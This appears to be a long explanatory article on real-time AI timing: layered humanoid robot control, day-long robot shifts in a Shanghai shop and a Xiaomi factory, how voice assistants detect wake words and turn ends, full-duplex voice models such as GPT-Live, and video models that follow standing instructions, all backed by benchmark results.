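System 0, the 1,000 Hz network, keeps the robot upright. It takes in the state of the joints and the motion of the body, and makes the body follow System 1's targets without falling over. With 10 million parameters it is tiny by the standards of VLAs. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, in over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, and says that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It receives neither images nor words. Whatever the instruction, and even while the upper networks are working on stale information, the balancing carries on. (This makes a robot on legs awkward to stop, since cutting the power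 makes it fall.)

Figure's main demonstration is a video of a robot that unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes away in cabinets across the kitchen, then reloads the machine and starts it. The run lasts four minutes and contains 61 separate walking and handling actions, with no human intervention. At one point the robot closes a drawer with its hip because its hands are full. Figure gives no success rate, and one video isn't enough to estimate how often such a run fails.

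### When the large model is six seconds behind

Helix runs on the robot itself. Many smaller robots can't carry a computer powerful enough for a large VLA, or the battery to power it, so they have to send images to another machine and receive actions back. *AsyncVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2026) measured round trips of 0.28 to 6 seconds over ordinary WiFi between a small wheeled robot and a workstation.

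Real-time chunking can't bridge a six-second delay, because the old chunk of actions has to last until the new one arrives. If the delay is *d* steps and a chunk is *H* steps long, the number of steps between computations must be at least *d* and at most *H* − *d*, so the delay can't exceed half a chunk. The chunks in this project cover about two and a half seconds, which limits the delay to about 1.25 seconds.

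Hirose and colleagues run a model of about 8 billion parameters on the workstation, up to five times a second. The model receives the robot's image and a goal, which may be a position or a sentence. It sends back a compressed set of numbers that encodes its suggested path, along with the time at which the robot took the image. The robot stores its recent images, so it can use this time to look up the one the suggestion refers to. A network of 76 million parameters on board the robot then takes in the suggestion, the old image and the current image, and computes the next movements eight times a second. Comparing the two images shows what has changed in the meantime, for instance that a person has stepped into the corridor.

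During training, the researchers gave the large model images from random moments in the past but always gave the small model the newest ones, so that the small model learned not to rely too heavily on outdated suggestions from the large one. Because people rarely jump in front of robots in the available recordings, the researchers also gave more weight to stretches in which the robot's path changed suddenly.

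The AsyncVLA paper compares three systems over 20 runs each, two in each of ten cluttered places, with goals 12 to 30 metres away. Pedestrians got in the robot's way in at least one of the two runs at each place. AsyncVLA reached the goal without a collision in 17 runs (85%), the large model alone in 9 (45%), and a small model running entirely on the robot in 5 (25%). The paper's "40% higher success rate" is a difference in percentage points. On average, the large model hit a pedestrian about once per run, and AsyncVLA once in ten runs.

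Moving the small network from the robot to the workstation cut success from 85% to 30%. The network's architecture hardly differed, so nearly all of the gain came from having a network on the robot that computed from the current image. Training both networks together also mattered, because success was only 25% when the researchers trained the small network and left the large one unchanged. The system did no better than the large model at following spoken-style directions, such as how to approach a target as well as where it is (75% against 83%, in twelve places).

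The robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, slow enough for the onboard network to steer around people. In six seconds it could still travel 1.8 metres, far enough to hit someone. Avoiding people would be harder at a walking pace, which Hirose and colleagues didn't test.

### A day in a shop

The experiments so far last seconds or minutes. In November 2026 two Chinese companies published runs that lasted a working day.

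At 10 a.m. on 2 November, six Genie G2 robots began a 24-hour shift in a convenience store in Shanghai. Their manufacturer, AgiBot, sold more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than any other maker. The store stayed open to customers, and AgiBot streamed the shift live. A G2 has a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base, so it doesn't have to balance on legs (Łysoń, 2026, *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*). To make the work harder, testers mixed up ordinary and sugar-free cola, moved the chewing gum to other shelves and blocked the aisles with people and boxes.

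Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) gives the company's count of 1,730 completed tasks. The robots greeted or served customers 683 times, fetched or delivered 369 orders, made 147 coffees and 126 hot meals, patrolled or restocked the shelves 277 times, and cleared tables 128 times. That averages about 12 tasks per robot per hour. Łysoń warns against reading this as a measure of speed, because two fifths of the tasks were greetings and customer service, and nobody outside the company knows how long each robot worked.

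AgiBot passed four of the six robots and failed two. The shelf robot rarely started a task by itself and couldn't keep up with the store. The table-cleaning robot left its planned route and went out of the door. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) adds that this happened on the night shift, after the robot found a full rubbish bin.

Customers' orders prompted the coffee, hot-food and delivery robots to act, and people coming through the door prompted the greeter. The shelf robot had no such prompt. A person or program has to notice a gap on the shelf and decide when to fill it, and the shelf robot did this too rarely. One robot on one day is weak evidence, but faster chunks could not have fixed this problem. The cleaning robot failed differently, because it left its work area but kept moving without trouble.

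AgiBot said it tracked how often people took over from the robots, how long the robots took to recover from faults, and how much of the time they were available, but according to Łysoń it published no full figures for any of these. TechSpot noted that the reports also didn't specify whether individual robots stopped for charging or maintenance. The livestream proves that robots were working in the store for 24 hours, but not that each robot worked the whole time or without human help.

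### A shift in a car factory

Xiaomi's run was more repetitive and had fewer surprises. On 3 November the company showed two full-size humanoids working an eight-hour shift in its car factory. They took long, soft plastic covers for the centre console out of boxes and slotted them into a rack in the right order. The covers bend and slip, which makes the job harder than it looks. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports the company's claim that the robots met the station's needs for the full day and corrected their own errors.

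*人形机器人开始拼真活，光跑跳翻跟头的路子走不远了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes how the robots corrected errors. When a cover jammed in its slot or a suction cup slipped, the robot pulled the part out and tried again. Human safety staff stood by throughout but, according to the article, never stepped in. The robots stopped only to charge.

Xiaomi disclosed neither the number of parts sorted nor the success rate over the shift, according to the news site Electrek, cited in Maxam (2026), *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*. Maxam also reports that success rose from 90.2% to 98% between March and July, but at another station, where robots feed in self-tapping nuts. For the station with the plastic covers, 辛 (2026), in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单*, reported a success rate of 90% in July. If the rate in November was similar, the robots must have retried often,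 or the station must have tolerated some misplaced parts.

A shift like this consists of one short task repeated throughout, so its length tests reliability more than planning. Xiaomi's longest chain of different tasks was much shorter, at a little over half an hour. In a staff apartment block, a robot running the company's newer model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, worked through more than 50 tasks in three rooms. It swept the floor, collected used tissues and cups, and straightened the sofa cushions. A planning program on top of the model chose each next task. At the end, the robot turned around in the middle of the room to check for anything it had missed, then left.

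## How does a voice assistant decide that it has been spoken to?

The robot that greeted customers in the Shanghai shop could treat anybody who came through the door as a cue. A voice assistant has a harder task, because most of the sound that reaches its microphone is not meant for it, such as people talking to each other, a television, or someone singing along to the radio. The assistant has to pick out the requests and find where each one starts and stops.

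Early phone assistants relied on the user to hold down a button while speaking. Designers have since used software to determine first when a request starts, then when it ends, and most recently whether to divide the conversation into requests at all.

### Words that work like a button

The iOS 8 update of September 2014 let iPhone users start Siri by saying "Hey, Siri", according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. A phrase like this is called a *wake word*. Smart speakers, which usually stand across the room from their users, depend on wake words such as "Alexa" and "Hey Google".

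A wake word replaces the button with a small continuous system. The speaker constantly processes sound from its microphone, on the device itself, and looks for one pattern. When it finds a good enough match, it activates, lighting up and normally sending sound to the company's servers, where larger programs work out what the person wants. The assistant on the servers is still query-driven, but the person no longer starts the query directly. Instead, a program starts it when it estimates that a sound was the wake word.

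Any such estimate is sometimes wrong. Requiring a closer match makes the program activate less often when nobody has called it, but also makes it fail to respond more often when somebody has.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured these false activations by playing 134 hours of television to seven smart speakers in a cabinet. The shows came from 12 series and contained more than a million words. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and the team also checked network traffic and any recording logs the companies offered. They counted an activation as false if the subtitles around that moment didn't contain the wake word. They ran the experiment twice in the United States and twice in Britain.

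The speakers activated falsely up to 0.95 times an hour. In the American runs, the worst speaker activated falsely at 54 different points in the shows. Most false activations were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted 10 seconds or more, long enough to catch part of a private conversation. They were also hard to predict, since most recurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeat runs, although the sound was the same each time. Some of the words that triggered them sounded like the wake word, but many did not clearly resemble it. A home where the television is mostly off would presumably have fewer false activations.

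*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) lists more than 1,000 phrases that set off speakers by accident in tests of 11 devices from 8 manufacturers. It also describes a way to find new ones by using a pronouncing dictionary to look for words that sound similar to a wake word.

Both studies are six years old, but the problem persists. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), from Samsung, worked with 3,667 activations of a commercial assistant, which people had labelled as intended or not. They used a language model to check each activation after the software had transcribed it and before the assistant replied. Blocking every activation that the model was at least 85% sure was unintended stopped 55% of the false ones, but also 21% of the genuine requests in a large group with background noise, unclear speech or similar problems. Raising the threshold to 90%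 stopped 25% of the false activations and 11% of those genuine requests.

They then trained the checker on what people did next. If someone says "stop" or ignores the reply, they probably hadn't asked for anything. If they repeat the command, the checker probably blocked a real request. With this addition and the 90% setting, the checker blocked 41% of false activations and 6.5% of the difficult genuine requests. The test included some of the cases used to train the checker, so the true gain is probably smaller.

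False activations also led to lawsuits. In *Lopez v. Apple*, filed in 2019, Siri users accused Apple of recording their conversations without a "Hey, Siri" or a button press, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). Apple settled for $95 million, and a judge gave final approval in October 2025. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, according to OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*.

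A similar case against Google, also from 2019, ended on 13 October 2026, when a judge approved a $68 million settlement. Rijo reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (2026) that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations the devices recorded by mistake about $2 to $10. The plaintiffs alleged that Google's devices recorded and transmitted sound when nobody had said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, and that Google passed some recordings to outside contractors. They also alleged that breaking glass or a smoke alarm could activate the devices. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) also describes a complaint about advertisements that followed false activations.

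Google denied wrongdoing, and neither case went to trial, so no court established how often the devices recorded people by mistake. The privacy claims were the weaker part of the Google case. In 2022 the judge let people who had bought the devices sue as a group, but not the people the devices had recorded.

### When has the speaker finished?

Once an assistant is awake, its software has to detect when the request is over. The simplest way is to wait for silence. A *voice activity detector* classifies each short stretch of sound as speech or not. When the detector has found no speech for a set time, the software treats everything since the wake word as one query.

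OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how two generations of ChatGPT's voice mode decided that they had been spoken to. The first used one model to transcribe speech, a second to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, did all three jobs with one model, which made replies faster. But it still waited for silence before computing anything, and it could mistake a short pause or background noise for the end of the user's turn.

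Lengthening the silence threshold makes every reply slower, and shortening it makes the assistant cut people off. In *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded about 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors, and their measurements show why no threshold avoids both problems. When a speaker paused and then went on, the median pause was 0.51 seconds. When one speaker stopped and the other started after a gap, the median gap was 0.38 seconds. Pauses within a turn were therefore typically longer than gaps between turns. A detector that waits half a second would treat about half of the mid-turn pauses as the end of the turn, and would still delay every reply by at least half a second.

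Jiang and colleagues ran 14 systems on the recordings. A system got credit for detecting the end of a turn if it reported the end no more than a quarter of a second early or three seconds late. Reporting an end while the speaker was only pausing counted as a false alarm.

| System | Turn ends detected | False alarms at mid-turn pauses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loudness threshold | 71.8% | 63.2% | −117 ms |
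| OpenAI, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI, silence and meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| VAP, a predictor of who will speak next | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live, judged by when it replied | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |

OpenAI offers developers both of the detectors in the table. The one that uses only silence is fast and catches nearly every turn end, but it would cut people off at half of their pauses. The other also considers the words, and waits longer when the sentence seems unfinished. It almost never cut anyone off, but it missed 70% of the turn ends. That figure may overstate the problem, because the recordings were of people talking to each other and the detector had at most three seconds to detect each turn end. Someone waiting for an assistant would stay quiet, and the detector would probably recognize the end of the turn eventually. Gemini's delay includes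 the time it took to compute a reply and send it over the network.

Voice activity projection (VAP) did best overall. It continuously predicts who will be speaking over the next moments instead of waiting for silence. People seem to do something similar. In smooth handovers, the next speaker started a median of 151 milliseconds before the current one finished, and nearly two thirds of all handovers in the recordings overlapped. None of the 14 systems matched this timing without far too many false alarms.

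The same problem comes up in reverse while the assistant is talking. The user may say "no, stop", which should silence it, or "mhm", which shouldn't. Linguists call the second a *backchannel* because it shows attention without claiming the turn. An interruption sounds just like a backchannel for the first fraction of a second. OpenAI's silence-only detector reacted within 184 milliseconds but fired at nearly half of the backchannels. VAP waited about a second, caught 94.5% of real interruptions, and fired wrongly 10.7% of the time.

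### Models with no turns to detect

A full-duplex model can start computing before it knows that the user's turn is over. *Moshi*, released in 2024 by the French laboratory Kyutai, was an early research system of this kind. Its makers called it the "first real-time full-duplex spoken large language model", as quoted in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

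Moshi produces one *token*, a small unit of text, with each 80-millisecond frame of outgoing sound, and whether it speaks depends on that token. When the model isn't saying a word, the token is padding, which carries no text. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) measures how close the model is to speaking at any moment by the probability that it produces part of a word in that frame. This probability is 1 minus the combined probability of the two padding tokens.

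In May 2026 the American company Thinking Machines applied the same principle to a much larger model, TML-Interaction-Small. The company's *Interaction Models* describes how the model works in 200-millisecond slices, or *micro-turns*. In each one it takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and produces 200 milliseconds of output. As Sean Goedecke explains on his blog, the model still alternates between input and output, but the slices are so short that it seems to talk and listen at once.

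Suppose somebody takes three seconds to ask, "What's the capital of, um, Australia?" A turn-based assistant might treat the "um" and the pause after it as the end of the question. TML-Interaction-Small receives the question as 15 slices and computes an output for each one. If all goes well, the first 15 outputs are silence, including those during the pause, and the output for the next slice or the one after is the start of the word "Canberra". The model keeps receiving slices while the answer plays. It should continue the answer if the user says "mhm", but change it if the user says "sorry, I meant Austria".

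The model's silences are outputs. Both its silences and the user's become part of the conversation record from which it computes its next output. Fifty silent slices in a row mean that ten seconds have passed. This is why Thinking Machines says the model has a direct sense of elapsed time, which a model that receives only finished recordings doesn't have. The user's device automatically sends every slice to the server as a separate request.

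OpenBMB's *Duplex Mode Details* describes how an open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, chooses whether to speak. Once a second, the model takes in about a second of sound and, if the camera is on, a picture. It then computes one token. If this is a "listen" token, the cycle ends and the user hears nothing. If it is a piece of text, the model continues the sentence and the software converts it to speech. The server has to reserve a processor for the user throughout the session, even if the model never speaks. In turn-based mode, the same model occupies the processor only while it computes a reply.

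### Fast talker, slow thinker

A model of this kind has to finish each slice before the next one is due, so it can't be very large or pause to reason. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time, and Thinking Machines says its larger models are currently too slow to keep up.

The company's solution resembles Figure's humanoid, in which a slow network passes its output to a fast one. When a question needs substantial reasoning, a web search or another tool, the fast model sends the whole conversation to a slower *background model* and keeps talking while the background model works. As results come back, the fast model brings them into the conversation at a moment that suits what the user is doing.

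Thinking Machines tested the model on a benchmark it calls FD-bench. The versions and scenarios match Full-Duplex-Bench, but *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) lists an unrelated series that is also named FD-Bench. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes the Full-Duplex-Bench tests. Version 1 plays speech to the model and measures how quickly it responds and how often it takes the turn when the user only pauses, finishes, or interrupts. Version 1.5 adds sounds that overlap with the model's speech and records whether the model responds to them or carries on with what it was saying. The sounds are the user interrupting, the user saying "mhm", someone else talking to the user, and a voice in the background.

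The table gives some of the results. Version 1.5 has a maximum score of 100. Audio MultiChallenge measures intelligence and instruction following in spoken conversation. In the video test, a person in a clip does something and asks a question about it.

| Model | Delay before reply | Overlapping sounds (v1.5) | Audio MultiChallenge | Video questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s | 77.8 | 43.4% | 54.0% |
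| GPT-Realtime-2, least reasoning | 1.18 s | 46.8 | 37.6% | 57.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, most reasoning | 1.63 s | 47.8 | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, least reasoning | 0.57 s | 54.3 | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 2.14 s | 39.0 | n/a | 59.0% |

The model's delay of 0.40 seconds is the length of two slices. It has a large lead on overlapping sounds. It also came first in a test of spoken requests that require tools, getting 68% right against 58% for the best rival, though it needed the background model to do so. The fast model handles conversation better than its competitors, but it is often no better at reasoning or answering questions. Nearly every rival answered more of the video questions correctly. GPT-Realtime-2 beat it on Audio MultiChallenge when given time to reason, and also at following written instructions (95.2% against 89.7%). On a set of spoken reasoning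 problems, the fast model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model, and the latter score is about the same as those of the best reasoning rivals.

The rivals' scores on Audio MultiChallenge come from Scale AI, and those on the spoken reasoning problems from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Thinking Machines reported the other results itself, and its largest lead was on the benchmark closest to what it had built the model to do. The company also wrote two tests of its own for well-timed speech. *TimeSpeak* checks whether the model speaks at times the user has chosen, such as by reminding the user to breathe in and out every four seconds until told to stop. *CueSpeak* checks whether it speaks at the right cue, such as by supplying the correct word each time the user slips into another language. The company designed the CueSpeak examples so that a model must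 talk while the user is still talking to get full marks.

Each example in the two tests requires a response with a particular meaning within a particular time window. Another language model grades the responses, and a correct response at the wrong time scores zero. According to Thinking Machines, no existing model could do its new tasks in any meaningful way, and the other models stayed silent or gave wrong answers. These failures are unsurprising for an assistant that computes a reply only after a silence, because it cannot respond while the user keeps talking. The examples are also the company's own, so they are more useful for demonstrating a new ability than for measuring it.

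### The guess moves into the model

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* argues that a full-duplex model doesn't need to guess whether a pause means the speaker is done. The paper says full duplex "makes the guess redundant" because the model chooses from moment to moment whether to speak. Full duplex does remove the separate detector that made this guess, but tests by outside researchers suggest that the model still guesses, now many times a minute.

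Peng and colleagues wrote 40 monologues of about 50 seconds on everyday topics. They made ten versions of each, identical except for one sentence, and shortened the gaps between words so that pauses wouldn't invite a reply. Then they measured how often a model started to speak within four seconds of that sentence. PersonaPlex, a model that the chip maker Nvidia built on Moshi, did so in 10% of trials after an ordinary sentence and in 34% after a question to the model. A rhetorical question had no effect, so the model had learned to distinguish questions addressed to it from rhetorical ones. Silence was by far the strongest cue. When the speaker stopped for 1.5 seconds after an ordinary sentence, PersonaPlex spoke in 83% of trials. MiniCPM-o 4.5 did so in 98%, and almost never spoke without the pause.

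The words people use to end a turn had much less effect. When the speaker said "that's all from me" and went straight on talking, PersonaPlex spoke in 17% of trials. False statements and descriptions of danger had little effect on any of the models, which is a problem for assistants that are supposed to speak up unprompted. Moshi differed from the other models in that even silence increased how often it spoke only from 7% to 12%. Jiang and colleagues also found that Moshi responded to only 23% of turn ends and gradually fell silent in long sessions.

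*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on eight conversational skills, using 4,691 short audio clips, more than half of them from real conversations. One skill, *waiting*, required the model to stay silent while the user still held the turn. Another, *taking the turn*, required it to start a proper reply within the time a person would expect.

| Model | Waited when it should | Took the turn in time |
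|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 99.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 98.0% | 38.3% |
| Lychee-FD | 98.2% | 20.8% |
| Moshi | 82.2% | 36.2% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 51.7% | 65.2% |

Most of the models are slow to reply. Raon-SpeechChat replies fastest, but it talks over the user about half the time. Designers have long faced this tradeoff between slow replies and interruptions, but training now sets the balance instead of a number in a settings file. The models also seem to use the same timing in every situation. On average, the 14 models took the turn successfully in 61% of cases where a reply was due after a delay, but in only 8% of cases where it was due at once.

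However, the list isn't a clean test of full duplex, because Dong and colleagues include commercial models such as GPT-Realtime-2.1. Thinking Machines wrote in May that commercial services still relied on separate turn detectors. The list also omits TML-Interaction-Small and the model that most people now talk to.

### GPT-Live

That model is GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026 and made the default voice of ChatGPT. More than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. Paying users get GPT-Live-1, and everyone else gets a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini.

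GPT-Live processes incoming sound while it produces its own. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can also say "mhmm" to show that it is following, or stay quiet when the user asks it to. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes models that respond continuously "instead of waiting for a clearly defined turn to end". At launch, OpenAI did not disclose the models' size or the details of their architecture.

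Like Thinking Machines' model, GPT-Live uses a second model for questions that need a web search, longer reasoning or several steps with tools. It keeps the conversation going until the result arrives. At launch the second model was GPT-5.5, and users could choose how long it should think. OpenAI can replace the second model without retraining the one that talks. Using a second model also explains the largest improvements over Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 answered 75.2% of questions correctly and its predecessor 0.7%, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Separate checks monitor the audio during the call and can stop the model mid-response.

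In conversations of five to ten minutes, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode about three quarters of the time. OpenAI compared it only with its own earlier product, so this doesn't show how it ranks against Gemini or TML-Interaction-Small. OpenAI opened the model to developers in September, and *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported that it led GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. A silence threshold works especially badly for language learners because they pause often and for a long time while searching for words.

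OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 can still report its estimate of when a turn has ended, because many developers have built their software around turns. A ChatGPT call also still begins when the user taps the Voice button. The tap used to start a question, but it now opens a session in which the model keeps choosing whether to speak or stay silent until someone ends the call. OpenAI charges developers for the voice model by the minute.

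## Can a model speak up when nobody has just asked it anything?

People stop talking when they want a reply, and even full-duplex voice models rely heavily on that silence. A model watching a camera feed gets no such cue when a pan of water starts to boil. Frames arrive whether or not anything has happened, so the software has to decide at each one whether to speak.

"Tell me when the water boils" is a *standing instruction*, a request given once that applies to whatever the stream later brings. The person has already said what matters, and the model has to find the right time to speak. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction*, by Yao, Zhou and colleagues, begins with a different case, in which a toddler wanders towards a hot stove while nobody is asking for anything. The paper presents a model from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, that watches live video and can speak at any second. To warn about the toddler,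 the model would have to decide what to speak about as well as when.

Researchers often use "proactive" both for following a standing instruction, such as "tell me when the water boils", and for making a remark that nobody requested. They treat these as one ability, but the two need different evidence. Anyone can replay the video to check whether the water was boiling, but somebody has to judge whether an unrequested remark was worth making in the first place.

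### Four ways to pick the moment

VideoLLM-online, a research model from 2024, decides whether to speak as part of its ordinary text output. After each video frame, it produces a token that means either "stay silent" or "respond", and it writes a sentence only if the token is "respond". *Em-Garde* (Zheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the idea of an assistant that takes a request in advance and then watches for the right time to respond.

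Such a model is hard to train because silence is nearly always the correct output. In a one-minute clip with one decision a second and a single remark halfway through, 59 of the 60 correct outputs are silence, so a model that never speaks gets 98% of them right. In training JoyAI, Yao and colleagues therefore gave the tokens different weights: 1.5 for a response, 1 for the first silence in a run, and 0.4 for each further silence. In the example, the two runs of silence weigh 24.8 in total and the remark weighs 1.5, a ratio of about 17 to 1 instead of 59 to 1.

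In *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild* (2026), an overlapping team, Yao, Gu and colleagues, tried weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the repeated silences in a related model. Average scores rose with the weight, apparently because the model made fewer mistimed remarks, but a weight of 1 made it too quiet for tasks such as live commentary.

A separate, much smaller network can instead decide when the model speaks. *Proact-VL* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for a video-game commentator. After each second of video, the small network takes in part of the large model's internal state and computes the probability that the model should speak now. If the probability reaches a set threshold, the large model produces about a second of speech. The training labels marked the seconds in which human commentators had spoken. An additional training term penalized frequent switching between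 speech and silence, as well as talking more or less than the humans did overall. Without this term, the model's score for well-timed remarks fell from 60 to 11 out of 100.

Raising the threshold τ makes the model talk less. Over the first five minutes of one game, it spoke almost continuously at τ = 0.1. At 0.5, it stayed silent for 20 seconds, talked for a while, and later alternated between the two. At 1.0, it never spoke, because the probability can't quite reach 1.

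Zheng and colleagues moved the hard thinking to the moment of the request. When someone asks to hear about boiling water, their system, Em-Garde, uses a model with 7 billion parameters to translate the request into visible cues, such as "vigorous bubbling" or "sustained steam emission". After that, a smaller model only has to compare each new two-second clip with the cues. It turns both into lists of numbers and measures their similarity. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the similarity between cue *i* and the clip at time *t*, the system triggers when, for at least one cue,

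*s*ᵢ(*t*) − *s*ᵢ(*t* − 1) > θ

The default threshold θ is 0.04. A trigger starts a larger model, which writes the reply and checks that it fits. The comparison loop can process 10 to 15 pictures a second on a data-centre processor, however long the session lasts. Because the system reacts to jumps in similarity, a sudden change of scene can cause a false trigger. Raising θ reduces false triggers but increases missed events, which Zheng and colleagues consider a poor trade-off in healthcare or surveillance but a reasonable one in a home.

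The last method needs no training. Every second, the software shows an ordinary vision-language model the latest pictures and prompts it to report or stay silent. Earlier attempts did poorly, partly because models didn't follow such prompts reliably. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SimplePro*, got much better results from a 4-billion-parameter model by improving the prompt. Their prompt contains the user's request, up to four recent pictures, a limited history of older ones, and a list of what the model has already reported. It also tells the model to work out whether the request calls for one report or one per event, not to report an event again while it continues, and to ignore mere preparations. For example, if the user asks to be told when a box is sealed, the model should stay silent when the flaps close.

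On a benchmark called StreamingBench, SimplePro gave its first answer within two seconds of the right moment in 54.8% of cases, against 41.2% for the best system that developers had trained specially for such tasks. OVO-Bench also includes requests that need several reports. Its score, F1, combines the share of reports that are right (precision, *P*) with the share of events the system catches (recall, *R*):

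*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

SimplePro scored 35.2 out of 100 there, just ahead of the best trained system at 34.2. The same model scored 16.4 with a prompt from earlier work. Even with the new rules, it often repeated itself, and a filter that deleted consecutive identical answers accounted for 5.4 of the 35.2 points.

### How well do models follow a standing instruction?

*OmniPro* (2026), from Renmin University of China and Tencent, describes a benchmark with 2,700 tests on 1,262 videos. Each test opens with a standing instruction, such as to count the players on the field every time the referee blows the whistle, or to give an alert when someone uses inappropriate language. In 84% of the tests, sound is necessary or helpful in addition to the picture.

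The benchmark has two modes. In the probe mode, the software queries the model about each event twice, once two to five seconds before it and once within three seconds after it. Both answers must be right. This measures whether the model can recognise the event when prompted. In the online mode, the model gets the instruction once and then receives the video frame by frame, with no further prompts. A response counts if it is correct and comes within three seconds of the event.

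Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in the probe mode, at 40.4%. In the online mode, MiniCPM-o 4.5 came first with an F1 of 20.9. It did fairly well at simple alerts (44.2) but badly at live narration (6.9) and at telling the user the next step of a task (7.9). The online test covered only three models, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so its scores are weak evidence of what a large commercial model could do.

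The online models' worst weakness was handling events that came late. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 29.1 on events in the first minute and 0.3 on events after the third. It could not be relied on to say when a pan of water boils after ten minutes. Keeping a longer history doesn't easily fix this. When Wang and colleagues let SimplePro's history grow until it filled the model's input, it scored 23.5 on OVO-Bench, compared with 35.2 when the software regularly cut the history back to the last eight entries.

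*IPIBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep up when a user edits or cancels a standing instruction, gives several at once, or asks an unrelated question while one is still active. It has 3,738 question-and-answer items on 1,831 videos. The software advances each video one second at a time, from four seconds before the event the model should report to four seconds after it. The model's first alert must come within one second of the event.

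| Kind of test | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for an event | 30.1% (GPT-4o) | 94.7% |
| Changing, cancelling or combining requests | 23.5% (GPT-5.4) | 96.0% |
| Mixing standing instructions with ordinary questions | 28.3% (Qwen3.5-Plus) | 96.7% |

On the simplest task, which only required an alert at the right time, GPT-5.4 scored 55%. A program that picked one of the nine seconds at random would score 33%. On the harder tasks, one wrong response fails the whole item. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested and may do better.

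Large models tended to speak too soon, and more than 90% of Gemini 3 Pro's timing errors were early. Li and colleagues found that the larger models often responded to incomplete evidence. For example, a model asked to report when a door opens might send an alert when a hand only approaches the handle. Some small models tended to speak too late, and over 90% of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's errors were late.

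Models also lost track of the instruction when the user asked something else in the meantime. A reminder after the extra question improved every model's score, but by less than five percentage points. Li and colleagues got a bigger improvement by keeping active requests in a separate memory that software updates whenever the user adds, edits or cancels one. Together with a filter on the timing of alerts, this memory raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on cancellations from 1.4% to 44.9%, and nearly all of the gain came from the memory.

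### Remarks that nobody requested

The toddler example comes from the JoyAI paper's introduction, not its evaluation. Yao and colleagues compared their model with the video-call assistants in the Doubao and Gemini apps in 58 cases, which covered alerts, counting, translation, timing, commentary and memory. They played each system the same video and asked it the same questions at the same moments. Five raters, who didn't know which system was which, scored the answers for quality and timing. JoyAI did better than Doubao in 77.6% of cases and better than Gemini in 87.9%, and it beat both in all ten alert cases.

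In one case, a person collapses on camera. JoyAI raised the alarm at once, Doubao did so four or five seconds later, and Gemini replied that it couldn't monitor the scene. According to its developers' documentation, the software underlying Doubao analyses the video only when the user speaks or the app sends a periodic prompt, which would explain the delay. Gemini also hung up after a little over two minutes without speech, and Doubao after about five, so neither could keep following a standing instruction through a longer silence.

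The JD.com team chose scenarios that favour a model like theirs, and the raters were all researchers in the field. The result is still good evidence that a small 8-billion-parameter model can follow standing instructions better than two popular apps could in mid-2026. It is almost no evidence about the toddler example, because the users in these tests had asked for something.

ByteDance has demonstrated a model that gives reminders requested earlier and also makes remarks nobody asked for. ByteDance Seed's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026) describes the model, which the company launched in August. When a museum visitor asks for a reminder when a particular bronze comes into view, the model gives it as the camera pans across the piece. Without being asked, it tells a user who pours whole coffee beans into an espresso machine's filter holder that they need grinding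 first, though this user presumably wanted help with the machine. It also offers unrequested directions to the pickup point when it spots a ride-hailing sign at an airport.

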